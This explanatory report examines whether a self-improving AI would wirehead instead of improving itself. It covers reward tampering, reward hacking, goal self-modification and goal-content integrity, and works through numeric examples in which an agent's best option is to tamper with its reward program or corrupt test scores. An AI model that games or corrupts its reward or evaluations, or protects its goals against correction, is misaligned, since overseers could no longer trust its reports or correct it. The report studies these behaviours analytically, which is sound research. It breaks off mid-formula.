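# Would a self-improving AI wirehead instead? Reward tampering and goal self-modification as limits on an intelligence explosion

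## What are wireheading, goal self-modification and recursive self-improvement?

Wireheading means getting a signal of success by corrupting the signal, or the evidence behind it, without achieving what the signal should measure. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers borrowed the word from science fiction, which had borrowed the idea from experiments on rats. Wireheading matters to the forecast that a machine able to improve its own design could start a chain of improvements and leave human intelligence far behind. Some people reply that such a machine would stop early, because faking success, or rewriting its own goals into ones that are always satisfied, would be easier than becoming more intelligent.

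### The rats and the word

In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist who had just come to McGill University in Montreal, wanted to know what mild electric currents did in a part of the rat's midbrain that regulates sleep and arousal. Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, taught him to implant the wires. Olds was new to the surgery, and the wire in his first rat ended up well forward of its target (Norgren, 2015, *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*). The rat died before they could finish testing it, and they never recovered the brain to check exactly where the wire had been.

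Olds switched the current on by hand when the rat was in a particular place, and the rat kept returning there. *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999) reprints his account of the tests that followed. Olds could steer the rat to almost any spot in its box by rewarding each step in the right direction with a small shock. After 24 hours without food, the rat was put on a T-shaped platform with mash in both arms. It received the shock halfway along the right arm, learned to run to that point and stop, and never went on to the food.

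Milner then built a box with a lever that closed the circuit, so that a rat could stimulate its own brain. The first rat pressed the lever about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the lever results for a larger group of animals.

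Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, found that rats pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour when the wire was in the most effective region. They would cross a grid that gave their feet painful shocks to reach a lever, and well-fed rats running for brain stimulation tolerated far more pain than rats running for food after 24 hours without it. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

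Retellings often go further than Olds's results. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that the stimulation displaced all interest in food, water, sleep and sex and led to early death. Olds's results varied with the position of the wire. Rats with the wire in the hypothalamus pressed the lever for as long as their bodies held out. With the wire further forward, one rat that pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed only 1,000 times when it had the lever for a full 24 hours, and Olds thought that such animals showed some genuine satiation.

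An animal will work very hard for a signal that normally comes with food or sex, even when it gets neither. But in these experiments humans implanted the wire, and a rat began to search for the pedal only after it had felt the first shock. To wirehead without such help, a machine would have to discover the weak point in its own reward system and have the means to reach it.

The American writer Larry Niven gave the idea its popular form. In his "Known Space" stories, a wirehead is a person with an implant that stimulates the brain's pleasure centre, and wireheads usually die because they neglect their basic needs. People often trace the word to his 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", but that may be a few years too early. In the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?*, a reader who skimmed the story found only "current addiction" in it, and found "wirehead" in a Niven story from 1973.

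### How a machine learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what it does. The score is called a reward, but it is only a number, and the method does not require the machine to feel anything. Norgren points out that for psychologists of Olds's day, reward meant pleasure.

Suppose a robot has to clean a room and a ceiling camera scores its work. The robot is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent takes an action, such as driving forward or sweeping. The environment returns an observation (whatever the robot's sensors pick up) and a reward, say 1 if the camera detects a clean floor and 0 if it detects dirt. The agent's policy is the rule that picks its next action based on everything that has happened so far.

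Rewards arrive over time, so the agent needs a way to add them up. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 with the symbol γ (gamma), sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The value of a policy is the total that the agent can expect from following it:

value = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on. Take γ = 0.9, and suppose that sweeping the room takes three steps and that the floor then stays clean. The robot earns 0 three times and 1 at every later step, so the value of sweeping is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + … = 7.29. Waiting in the corner is worth 0. The most that any policy could earn is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 10. With γ = 0.5 the same sweeping would be worth 0.25 out of a possible 2, because rewards three steps away then count for very little.

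A utility function assigns a value to each possible course of events, and an agent uses it to compare its options. It is more general than a reward. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) treats reinforcement learning as the special case in which the utility at each step equals the latest reward. Other utility functions could score a cleaning robot on the state of the floor or on its actions, regardless of the number its camera sends.

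Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, put the difference into two formulas. Write P(s | a) for the probability, by the agent's own estimate, that action a leads to state s, and P(r | s) for the probability of receiving reward r in that state. A reward agent picks the action with the highest

Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r

summed over all states and rewards. A utility agent picks the action with the highest

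Σ P(s | a) · u(s)

summed over all states, where u(s) is the utility of the state. The reward r does not appear in the second formula, so a broken sensor that reports a high r adds nothing to it. Everitt and Hutter compare this to the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about an "experience machine", which offers its user the most pleasant delusions and makes him useless to the real world. A reward agent would enter the machine and a utility agent would not.

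But someone has to write u down. That may be feasible for a goal like a clean floor, but it is much harder for a vague aim such as making people happy, and harder still when the agent represents the world inside a neural network that its designers cannot read. Reward is appealing in large part because it only requires someone to judge the results.

Agents also differ in how they arrive at an action. A model-free agent learns habits. It keeps an estimate of how much reward each action tends to bring in each situation, and after every step it moves that estimate a little towards what it actually got. In Q-learning, a standard method of this type, the rule is

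new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

where α sets the size of the correction. Nothing in the rule represents why an action pays. Such a robot would have to cover its camera once, by accident or in random exploration, and collect the reward, before a habit of covering it could form.

A model-based agent chooses actions by predicting their effects with an internal model of the world. It can predict, without ever trying it, that putting a photograph over the lens would bring a reward of 1 but leave the floor dirty. Whether it covers the lens depends on whether it aims for the reward or for a clean floor.

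### The cleaning robot's ways out

A robot that can do more than sweep could also get a high score by pushing the dirt under the rug. The camera still works and correctly registers no visible dirt, but the owner wanted the dirt gone. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. If hiding the dirt takes two steps and sweeping takes three, then at γ = 0.9 hiding has a value of 8.1 and sweeping 7.29, so a learning method that works correctly will learn to hide the dirt.

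Or the robot might tape a photograph of a clean floor over the lens. This is wireheading, the special case of reward hacking in which the agent corrupts the reward or the evidence behind it. If the taping takes one step, its value is 9. Because a real floor gets dusty again and the photographed one doesn't, the advantage over cleaning the floor would be larger in practice than these figures suggest.

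Everitt and Hutter mark the difference exactly by separating two rewards. A judge looks at the true state of the world and issues an inner reward. The agent receives an observed reward, which equals the inner reward unless the agent's tampering has distorted it. For the robot, the inner reward is the score that an unobstructed camera would give. With the dirt under the rug, both rewards are 1. With the photograph on the lens, the inner reward is 0 and the observed reward is 1.

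The robot could also edit its own program, replacing its goal with one that is always satisfied. This is goal self-modification. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The agent then only has to stop anyone from changing the function back. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification in their framework, because an agent that revises its estimates is still following a single policy that includes those revisions.

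Judged by the new goal, the robot's future after the edit is worth 10, the maximum, but judged by the old goal it is worth 0 if the robot then leaves the dirt where it is. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's willingness to make such an edit depends largely on whether it evaluates outcomes with its present or its future utility function.

Writers disagree on what counts as wireheading. Everitt and colleagues use the word only for an agent that subverts evidence or reward coming from the environment, and they say this is not a form of self-modification. They therefore warn that their safety proof for goal rewriting does not cover a chess agent that alters the chessboard program to reward it for games it has not won. Yampolskiy uses the word for any direct triggering of a reward system in place of the actions that should earn the reward. His list of ways machines might do this includes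 replacing the original goal with an easier one, and he calls an agent feeding itself false sensory input "indirect wireheading". He also applies the idea to people who counterfeit money and students who break into school computers to change their grades.

The broad use is common, but it can make arguments ambiguous. A claim such as "rational agents will not wirehead" may be true of the robot changing its goal but false of it tampering with its camera. This report therefore uses "wireheading" in the narrow sense from here on. It uses "the shortcut" for both wireheading and goal self-modification where the difference between them does not matter.

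### The intelligence explosion

In his 1965 article "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the British mathematician I. J. Good predicted what he called an intelligence explosion, which wireheading might prevent. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could, including better versions of itself, and those could do the same in turn.

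Good's argument concerns what the machine could do. An actual explosion also requires each generation to be able to find the next improvement and to go ahead and make it. The shortcut could prevent the second step. The philosopher David Chalmers allowed for this when he restated Good's reasoning as explicit premises in 2010. He used the term "motivational defeater" for a lack of motive, or a contrary motive, that keeps a system from using its capacity.

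Recursive self-improvement is the process Good described, in which an AI makes itself or its successor more capable, and the improved AI then does the same. In one version, a system rewrites itself. The clearest theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. It may rewrite any part of its source code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future utility.

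In the other version, a system builds a successor, a separate AI with its own training and goals. Present practice is closer to this, though people are still heavily involved. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported in "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Human review of such code has become a bottleneck.

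The two versions allow the shortcut in different ways. A system that can rewrite all of its own code can modify its own goals with the same tools it uses to speed up its planning. A system that builds a successor doesn't need to change its own goals, but it has to choose the successor's goals and judge whether the successor is better, probably with a test score. If the system has access to the testing code, it could corrupt that score as the robot corrupts its camera. Wireheading is therefore possible on either route, even for an AI that cannot edit itself.

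## Why might an AI prefer easy satisfaction to greater intelligence?

People who think easy satisfaction would prevent an intelligence explosion usually grant that an advanced machine could build a better one, but they doubt that it would do so.

### Where the doubt enters Good's argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out Good's reasoning in steps. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

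1. Absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ within decades.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ within decades after that.

So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ within a few centuries.

The step from AI+ to AI++ contains Good's idea. Chalmers imagines a chain of machines in which each makes a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount. The chain keeps going if every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis covers only what the machines could do, and the condition "absent defeaters" covers whether they do it.

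Chalmers uses "defeater" to mean anything that stops an intelligent system, human or artificial, from using its capacity to create intelligent systems. He reasons that someone who can do something, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. A capacity can therefore go unused because circumstances are bad, as in a war or an energy shortage (a situational defeater), or because the system lacks a motive to use it or has a motive not to (a motivational defeater).

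Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Structural obstacles limit the growth of intelligence itself. Humans might already be near the upper limit, or might be unable to build anything more intelligent than themselves. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. A correlation obstacle would arise if a self-improving ability, such as programming, grew without improving the abilities people care about, such as solving scientific problems. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which leave an existing capacity unused.

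Chalmers considers manifestation obstacles the most serious kind, and he thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. People might not want to build AI+, or governments might block it by law or force. AI+ systems might be disinclined to create successors because they were designed that way, or because they were intelligent enough to see that successors were not in their interests. *The Singularity: A Reply*, his later response to commentators, summarizes motivational defeaters as disinterest or a decision not to create successors. Wireheading would be one specific reason for such disinterest, but it is not among his examples, so he shouldn't be cited as having predicted it.

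Philosophers who reject the intelligence explosion have mostly done so for reasons unrelated to what an AI would want. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, notes that earlier critics tended to question the concept of general intelligence or deny that machines would soon reach the human level. His own case is about growth rates. Good ideas become harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and resources and physical laws impose limits. These obstacles would apply even to a machine that wanted only to improve itself.

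### Who made the wireheading version

The suspicion that a clever machine would try to avoid its work goes back at least to Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a textbook of the future describes a "law of least resistance". Under this law, a dull machine does what people tell it to do, while a smart one first considers whether it would be easier to do the task or to get out of it.

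In a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) write that a reinforcement learning agent whose only goal is to maximise expected reward may hijack its own reward function, and may be unable to become superintelligent. They give the second limit because such an agent does not model itself, and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware, not because it would be satisfied. This reason does not apply to an agent whose model of the world includes the computer it runs on, and an agent would need something close to such a model to tamper with its reward on purpose.

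Muehlhauser and Helm then set reward-maximising agents aside, because the future AI that concerns them would have a utility function over states of the world. They don't expect such an AI to wirehead, since they see no reason why great ability would lead a machine to decide one day that it had made enough paperclips and change its goals. They are therefore an early source for the claim that wireheading and superintelligence might exclude each other, but they apply it only to reward maximisers.

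In his survey of wireheading, Yampolskiy reports that some people hold a broader view, that any system intelligent enough to understand and change itself would get its reward directly and no longer be driven to do anything useful. He adds that nobody would then have a reason to invest in such machines.

The best-known version of this argument is a joke. In 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted what he called the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. It holds that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He gave no proof, and the word "theorem" is part of the joke. The blog post *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* presents the tweet as a reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI that keeps improving itself to amass as many paperclips as possible and ends up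 converting the Earth into paperclip factories. Bach's point was that hacking the reward would be far easier than converting the Earth.

The forum question *Artificial intelligence wireheading* later raised the point in earnest. It asks why a superintelligent agent would not simply increase the reward number itself, and suggests that most attempts at advanced AI would end with the machine "bricking" itself, or becoming unresponsive. A more recent forum post, *Wireheading as containment*, even proposes this as a safety measure. It argues that any sufficiently capable optimiser able to reflect on itself will notice that an internal simulation delivers utility faster and more reliably than the external world. The post concedes that a machine stuck in a high-reward loop has something very valuable to protect, which is a serious problem for the proposal.

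### The argument in five premises

None of these versions lists everything the conclusion depends on. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. The agent values the signal of success, whatever produces it.
2. The agent can reach the signal and set it.
3. Reaching the signal costs the agent less than improving itself.
4. Once the signal is as high as it can go, the agent has no reason to improve.
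5. Every system that could carry an intelligence explosion forward is like this.

If the first four hold for an agent, that agent stops improving itself. The fifth extends this limit to AI in general.

A reward agent doesn't dislike effort, although Bach's word "bother" makes it sound lazy. A difficult plan scores badly only because its reward arrives later or because the agent gets less reward while carrying it out.

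### A worked example

Suppose an AI writes software and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step for the quality of its work. Its discount factor is 0.99, so the most any policy could earn is 100. It currently earns 0.60 per step. It has three options.

It can carry on as it is. That is worth 0.60 × 100 = 60.

It can improve itself. Suppose that this takes 50 steps, during which its work suffers and it earns only 0.30, and that afterwards it earns 0.95 for ever. Since 0.99⁵⁰ is about 0.605, the value is

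30 × (1 − 0.605) + 95 × 0.605 ≈ 11.8 + 57.5 ≈ 69.

Or it can tamper with the program that computes its reward. Suppose it needs 10 steps to find and change the right lines, earns nothing in that time, and then receives 1 per step forever. Since 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, the value is 100 × 0.904, or about 90.

If the AI could not tamper with its reward program, it would improve itself, because 69 is more than 60, but when the program is within reach, it tampers instead. The argument is most persuasive in this case, where the AI has a real motive to become more intelligent but a stronger one to cheat.

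In the same example, tampering that takes T steps is worth 100 × 0.99ᵀ, which is more than improvement is worth for any T up to 36. The agent would therefore still tamper if it took 36 steps, more than three times as long as assumed, but at 37 steps it would improve itself instead.

A more patient agent might seem a better candidate for self-improvement, since it gives more weight to distant benefits. In fact patience helps the tampering as well:

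| Discount factor | Carry on | Improve | Tamper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 69 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 600 | 918 | 990 |

The impatient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, neither improves nor tampers, because the gains from either would come too late. The most patient agent tampers, and would do so even if it took 85 steps. As the discount factor approaches 1, the time spent reaching either outcome matters less, and the agent mainly compares the final rewards, which are 1 per step if corrupted and 0.95 if honest. The corrupted reward is higher because it can be perfect. The choice depends on which option is worth more in total, so "cheaper" is not quite the right word in the third premise.

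But this advantage shrinks as the agent gets better at its work. Suppose the improvement has already happened and the AI earns 0.95 without tampering. Continuing to work is now worth 95, and the 10-step tampering is still worth only 90, so the AI keeps working. It would tamper only if that took 5 steps or fewer. An agent has the most reason to tamper when it does badly at its task and could easily gain control of its reward.

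An AI that earns 0.95 out of a maximum reward of 1 also has little to gain from further improvement. On the same terms as before, an upgrade that raised its honest reward to 1 would be worth about 72, compared with 95 if it stayed as it is. An agent with a capped reward may therefore stop improving without wireheading. Anyone who expects a reward-seeking agent to drive an intelligence explosion has to assume that its developers keep setting harder tasks or that its reward has no upper limit.

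### How well do the premises hold up?

The argument assumes an agent that pursues the reward signal itself, and critics have mostly attacked that assumption. They say an AI capable of turning the Earth into paperclips would know that changing its paperclip counter doesn't make any paperclips, so it would judge that plan by its understanding of its goal and reject it.

A defender of the argument can answer that an agent may understand that it is cheating and cheat anyway. If developers train the agent on the counter, it has no obvious reason to care what they intended when they built it.

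Defenders of the wireheading argument can also accuse its critics of inconsistency. Many of them warn that it is extremely hard to give an AI the goals its developers intend. If developers could instil "make paperclips" so firmly that the agent saw through every fake paperclip, they could presumably instil "harm nobody" just as firmly, and the danger would mostly disappear. If they can't do either, agents that settle for corrupted signals should be at least as common as agents that cause catastrophes. The critics reply that the two failures don't count equally, because developers will have many chances to get the safeguards wrong and one bad failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

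The charge of inconsistency seems fair against someone who is certain that advanced AI will never wirehead. But it does little to show that wireheading limits intelligence, because it implies only that some systems will wirehead and others will do harm. It also overlooks the possibility that training might produce an agent that wants neither the reward signal nor the intended result, but something else that happened to accompany reward during training. A chess program, for example, might end up valuing boards full of pieces, and it would then have no more reason to corrupt its reward than to play good chess.

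The argument for goal self-modification needs a different first premise, because an agent with its own utility function may not care about any outside signal. Yampolskiy suggests that an agent that fully understood its design might conclude that its overall aim is to fulfil goals in general, whatever its particular goal, and could then swap a hard goal for an easy one. Whether this is plausible depends on goal-content integrity, the tendency of goal-directed agents to keep their present goals. *Wireheading as containment* makes the stronger claim that wireheading is a feature of "any coherent utility function under self-reflection". It offers no derivation, and Everitt and Hutter's utility agent is a counterexample where corrupted rewards are concerned.

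The premise that the agent can reach its reward signal becomes more plausible as the agent becomes more capable. Yampolskiy thinks that hiding the reward function, or fixing it in hardware, would probably work for early systems below the human level. He expects it to backfire with a superintelligent one, which could break the protection, get at the reward through a third party, or manipulate the designers. *Artificial intelligence wireheading* makes the same point about developers who keep adding safeguards, because each one gets weaker as the agent gets more intelligent. The premise needs little further support for a self-improving AI, because an AI that can redesign its own training already has to know how the reward enters into it.

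As an AI becomes more capable, tampering gets easier, while each further improvement may get harder. This supports the premise that tampering is easier than self-improvement. Thorstad gives examples from other fields of progress becoming harder. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, and the industry kept up the pace only by hugely increasing labour and capital.

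If AI research goes the same way, the improvement in the example might take 100 steps instead of 50. It would then be worth about 54, less than carrying on without it, so the agent would not undertake it even if tampering were impossible. Thorstad makes no claim about motives, but if he is right about growth, tampering becomes more attractive relative to improvement with every generation.

Africa and Ting, in *Does self-evaluation enable wireheading in language models?*, give formal conditions under which an agent does strictly better by controlling its reward channel than by concentrating on the task. They use a standard mathematical model in which the agent sees only part of the state of its environment. So the premise that tampering is the easier way to get reward can hold exactly for a defined class of problems. Whether it holds for a particular AI depends on how that AI earns its reward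 and what it can access.

The premise that a satisfied agent has no reason to improve seems to hold in the example. Once the AI receives 1 at every step, it expects a total of 100. Spending another 50 steps on self-improvement at a reward of 0.30, then returning to 1, would lower the total to about 72. An upgrade that didn't interrupt the reward would leave the total at 100, so the agent would be indifferent to it. This assumes that the reward has a maximum and that the corrupted signal lasts.

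The blog Slate Star Codex (2015) describes what might happen if the reward has no maximum. An AI that is supposed to cure cancer sets its count of cured cancers to the highest number its memory can hold, then tries to acquire more memory so that it can hold higher numbers. A superintelligent version might take over the world's computers and convert other things into computers. In this case, wireheading itself gives the AI a reason to become more capable. The second assumption fails if the agent expects someone to repair the reward program or switch it off.

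The argument's most demanding premise is that every relevant system would prefer easy satisfaction. Humans, the only generally intelligent beings we have observed, don't all behave this way. Most people know that some drugs produce intense pleasure and could get hold of them, but pursue much harder goals instead. To explain the exceptions, Yampolskiy suggests that people without a goal they would never give up are more likely to wirehead, while those with one are practically immune. This explanation is speculative, and even if it were correct it would not help the argument, because it implies that an AI with a firm goal would be immune too.

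Chalmers considers a reply to motivational defeaters in general that applies here. A proponent of the explosion can say that a single AI+ is enough if it greatly values creating greater AI+. He accepts that this may be right if such a system comes first, but if it comes later, other AI+ systems might be able to control it and block the path to AI++. So the explosion does not require most advanced systems to want improvement, and a defender of the fifth premise has to explain why not even one would.

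### Three conclusions of different strength

People who make the argument don't always say how much they want to conclude from it. The premises could lead to any of these:

- **No AI improves itself.** Every system takes the shortcut before it makes its first improvement.
- **Improvement stops at a certain level.** Systems improve until tampering becomes the more valuable option, and then they stop.
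- **Some systems stall.** Wireheading ends some attempts at self-improvement and not others.

The claim that no AI improves itself is too strong, even for an agent that seeks only reward. A weak system may be able to make itself a little better long before it can find its reward program. If the AI in the example needed 200 steps to tamper, tampering would be worth only about 13, and the AI would improve itself instead. The claim holds only if tampering is the better option from the start, which the premises don't guarantee.

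The conclusion that improvement stops at a certain level fits the premises better, and the Lebowski theorem suggests it. Slate Star Codex explains why there might be such a level. Animals did not evolve a defence against heroin in hundreds of millions of years because, until recently, no species was intelligent enough to make the pure drug. Similarly, reinforcement learning might work well in a machine as intelligent as a dog, and perhaps in one as intelligent as a human, but go wrong in a superintelligent one that can reach its own reward.

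In the example, the AI that needed 200 steps to tamper improves itself and now earns 0.95 per step. It can also tamper faster, say in 10 steps. It keeps working, since over 100 steps working earns 95 and tampering earns 90. But if its developers then give it a harder task, on which it earns 0.60 per step again, tampering immediately becomes its best option. Tampering is also better than another improvement if the next one offers the same terms as the last.

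Reward tampering can cap an intelligence explosion only if it becomes attractive to an AI somewhere below AI++. If an AI can tamper with its reward only once it is superintelligent, as Slate Star Codex suggests, most of the explosion will have happened by the time it stops improving itself. The blog argues that tests on weaker systems could then give false reassurance, because the failure would appear only when nobody could stop the machine. One reason to expect tampering earlier is that work on improving an AI's training is also practice in finding where its reward comes from.

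There may also be no level of ability at which an agent both can wirehead and would choose to. Tomasik (2014), writing about organisms and machines that fake their own reward signals, suggests that many agents will naturally avoid it, either because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to see that it would satisfy their goals less, judged by their current beliefs and values. No such level would exist if every agent fell into one of these two groups. Tomasik calls the argument speculative. It is most convincing for agents whose goals are about the world, because greater understanding gives an agent that wants only reward no reason to refuse.

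The conclusion that some systems stall requires the fewest assumptions. It needs only some agents that pursue the reward signal and can tamper with it, and it holds even if the fifth premise is false. But it does not limit AI as a whole. Suppose each generation has a 10% chance of stalling, and an explosion takes ten generations in a row without a stall. A single line of machines then has about a 35% chance of reaching an explosion. If twenty lines run independently, the chance that at least one does is above 99.9%.

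These figures are invented, and the assumption that the lines are independent matters more than the 10%. If all twenty lines used the same design and shared its weakness, they would stall together, and the chance of an explosion would return to 35%.

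## Would an agent that can rewrite its goals choose easier ones?

The main reply to the argument for goal self-modification is that an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal. Suppose a chess program could rewrite itself so that every position counted as a win. It would then win fewer games, and since it still aims to win games when it makes the choice, it would leave its goal alone.

### The case for protecting a goal

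The best-known version of this reply is Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that almost all self-improving systems would protect their utility functions from modification. He called this a drive, meaning a tendency that a sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract it.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from March 2008, Omohundro (2009) starts with a system that takes whatever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal. Because changes to its own software or hardware affect everything it does afterwards, the system has a strong motive to improve itself, for example by adopting a faster algorithm. But an edit that subtly shifted its goal would do lasting harm, judged by the goal it has now. Omohundro concludes that the system would study its own workings closely before changing them. It would also state its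 goals explicitly, because its future versions will edit themselves too, and they can serve the present goals only if those goals are clear.

Omohundro also has to explain why the system would have a utility function. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller drives in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors in a market or an ecosystem exploit such weaknesses, which pushes agents towards consistency, but this only removes the weaknesses that happen to be exploited. A self-improving AI could look for all of its weaknesses in advance. In the limit, he says, it would act as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

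This step is weaker than the rest, because an agent that never meets anyone able to exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. But the argument for protecting goals can still apply to an agent that isn't perfectly consistent, as long as it has a goal, can predict how an edit would change its later behaviour, and cares about the result.

In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books might adopt the goal of burning them at an arsonist's suggestion, and would then work against everything it had wanted. Much milder changes also count as losses. In Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess robot resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would spend less time on chess. Omohundro allows for a few unusual situations in which a system would change its utility function.

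Nick Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, the things an agent pursues for their own sake. An agent will routinely change its subgoals as it learns. A chess program whose final goal is to win may give up on an opening that keeps losing, because doing so serves that goal.

Omohundro derives both self-improvement and goal protection from the premise that an agent's edits to itself have permanent effects. If he is right, an agent clever enough to edit itself has reason to become more capable and to leave its goals alone. Under the argument for easy satisfaction, the agent would instead have reason to change its goals and no reason to become more capable.

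### The pill

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, made the same point with an analogy in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He was answering people who thought that nobody could build a reliably friendly AI, because a powerful one could edit its source code and break any constraint. He replied that access to its code lets an AI change its motives but doesn't give it a motive to do so. He would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy committing murder, because he currently prefers that people not die.

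In *Preference stability*, an online article, Gandhi turns down a similar pill. The article then applies the reasoning to a paperclip maximiser, an agent that always takes the action it expects to lead to the most paperclips. The agent doesn't edit itself to stop wanting paperclips, because it expects that its future self would then make fewer of them. By the same reasoning, an agent that understands how its code affects the world has reason to build only agents with goals like its own.

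The murder pill is too easy an example, because almost everyone finds its effect repellent. A pill that would make you perfectly content with whatever happened to you is a harder case. Some people would take it. Someone who wants above all to feel content has good reason to, but a parent who wants their child to be safe would notice that the pill does nothing for the child. Whether the analogy carries over to an AI depends on whether its goal is more like the parent's or that of the person who wants to feel content.

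For a paperclip maximiser the two pills are equally bad, since both lead to fewer paperclips. But a designer could also build an agent that resembles the person seeking contentment, perhaps without intending to. Omohundro gives the example of a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is to maximise the count, it can increase the count without playing, but this gains it nothing if its utility function is about games actually won.

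### A rule and a first proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine can rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful according to its present utility function, even when the rewrite would change that function. This protects its goal. A machine built to win at chess could not switch to a utility function that always returns 1, because no valid proof could show that the switch leads to more wins. The machine would still change its goal if it could prove that doing so served the present goal better.

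Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tried to show that an agent would behave like this even if its designers never gave it such a rule. At each step, Hibbard's agent chooses an action together with the policy that will make its next choice. The value of following policy π after history h is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where a′ is the action that π picks and π′ is the policy it hands over to. The last term is an average over the observations that might follow a′, weighted by their probabilities. The agent picks the combination of action and next policy with the highest value.

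Hibbard's proof works by contradiction. Suppose switching to a different policy were strictly better for the agent than keeping its own. Then the new policy would have to do strictly better after at least one possible observation. But after any observation, the original policy picks the best available combination of action and next policy, so no other policy can do strictly better. The agent therefore gains nothing by replacing its policy, and so gains nothing by changing its utility function.

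The proof assumes that the discount factor is constant and that nothing in the environment can read or alter the agent's program. It also assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Hibbard defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to modify itself for no gain.

Everitt and colleagues point out that without that assumption, Hibbard has shown only that leaving itself unmodified is among the agent's best options. Rewriting its goals might be equally good by the agent's calculation, and a designer who wants a safe agent needs to know that every optimal choice is safe. Hibbard's statement even holds for a kind of agent that might wreck itself by accident because it doesn't realise that its edits have consequences.

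### The self-modification model

Standard reinforcement learning assumes that an agent's actions change its environment but never the agent itself. This is unrealistic for a machine that is part of the world it acts on. Everitt and colleagues give the examples of a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. Both have changed how they will act in future, though only the robot did so on purpose.

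Their model therefore splits each action into two parts:

aₜ = (world action, uₜ₊₁)

The world action is whatever the agent does to its surroundings, such as moving a knight. The other part, uₜ₊₁, is the agent's utility function at the next step. To keep its utility function unchanged, the agent chooses uₜ₊₁ = uₜ.

In a parallel version of the model, the agent picks its next policy directly. The two versions are almost equivalent. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives the maximum score only when the latest action is the one the policy prescribes, and an agent with that function would follow the policy. The versions differ only for an agent whose way of evaluating the future changes when its goals do.

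The model deliberately lets the agent make any modification at any time without using any resources, which no real machine can do. If the agent still keeps its goal, the reason must be how it evaluates its options, because nothing prevents it from changing the goal.

The utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by the total it can expect under its original utility function, u₁, given the actual effects of all its modifications. For this measure, they assume that u₁ captures what the designers want.

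### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in whether they score future events with their present utility function or the one they will have by then, and in whether they expect their future actions to come from their present policy or the one they will have by then.

The symbol hₖ stands for everything that has happened up to and including step k, except the record of modifications. Eₚ is an average over the futures in which the agent's present policy picks every action, and Eₙ is an average over the futures in which each action comes from whatever new policy the agent has at that point. In each formula, the agent is choosing at step 1.

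The hedonistic agent maximises

Eₚ[ u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + … ]

The agent scores each step with the utility function it will have chosen by then, so it can raise its score by choosing one that is easier to satisfy.

The ignorant agent maximises

Eₚ[ u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + … ]

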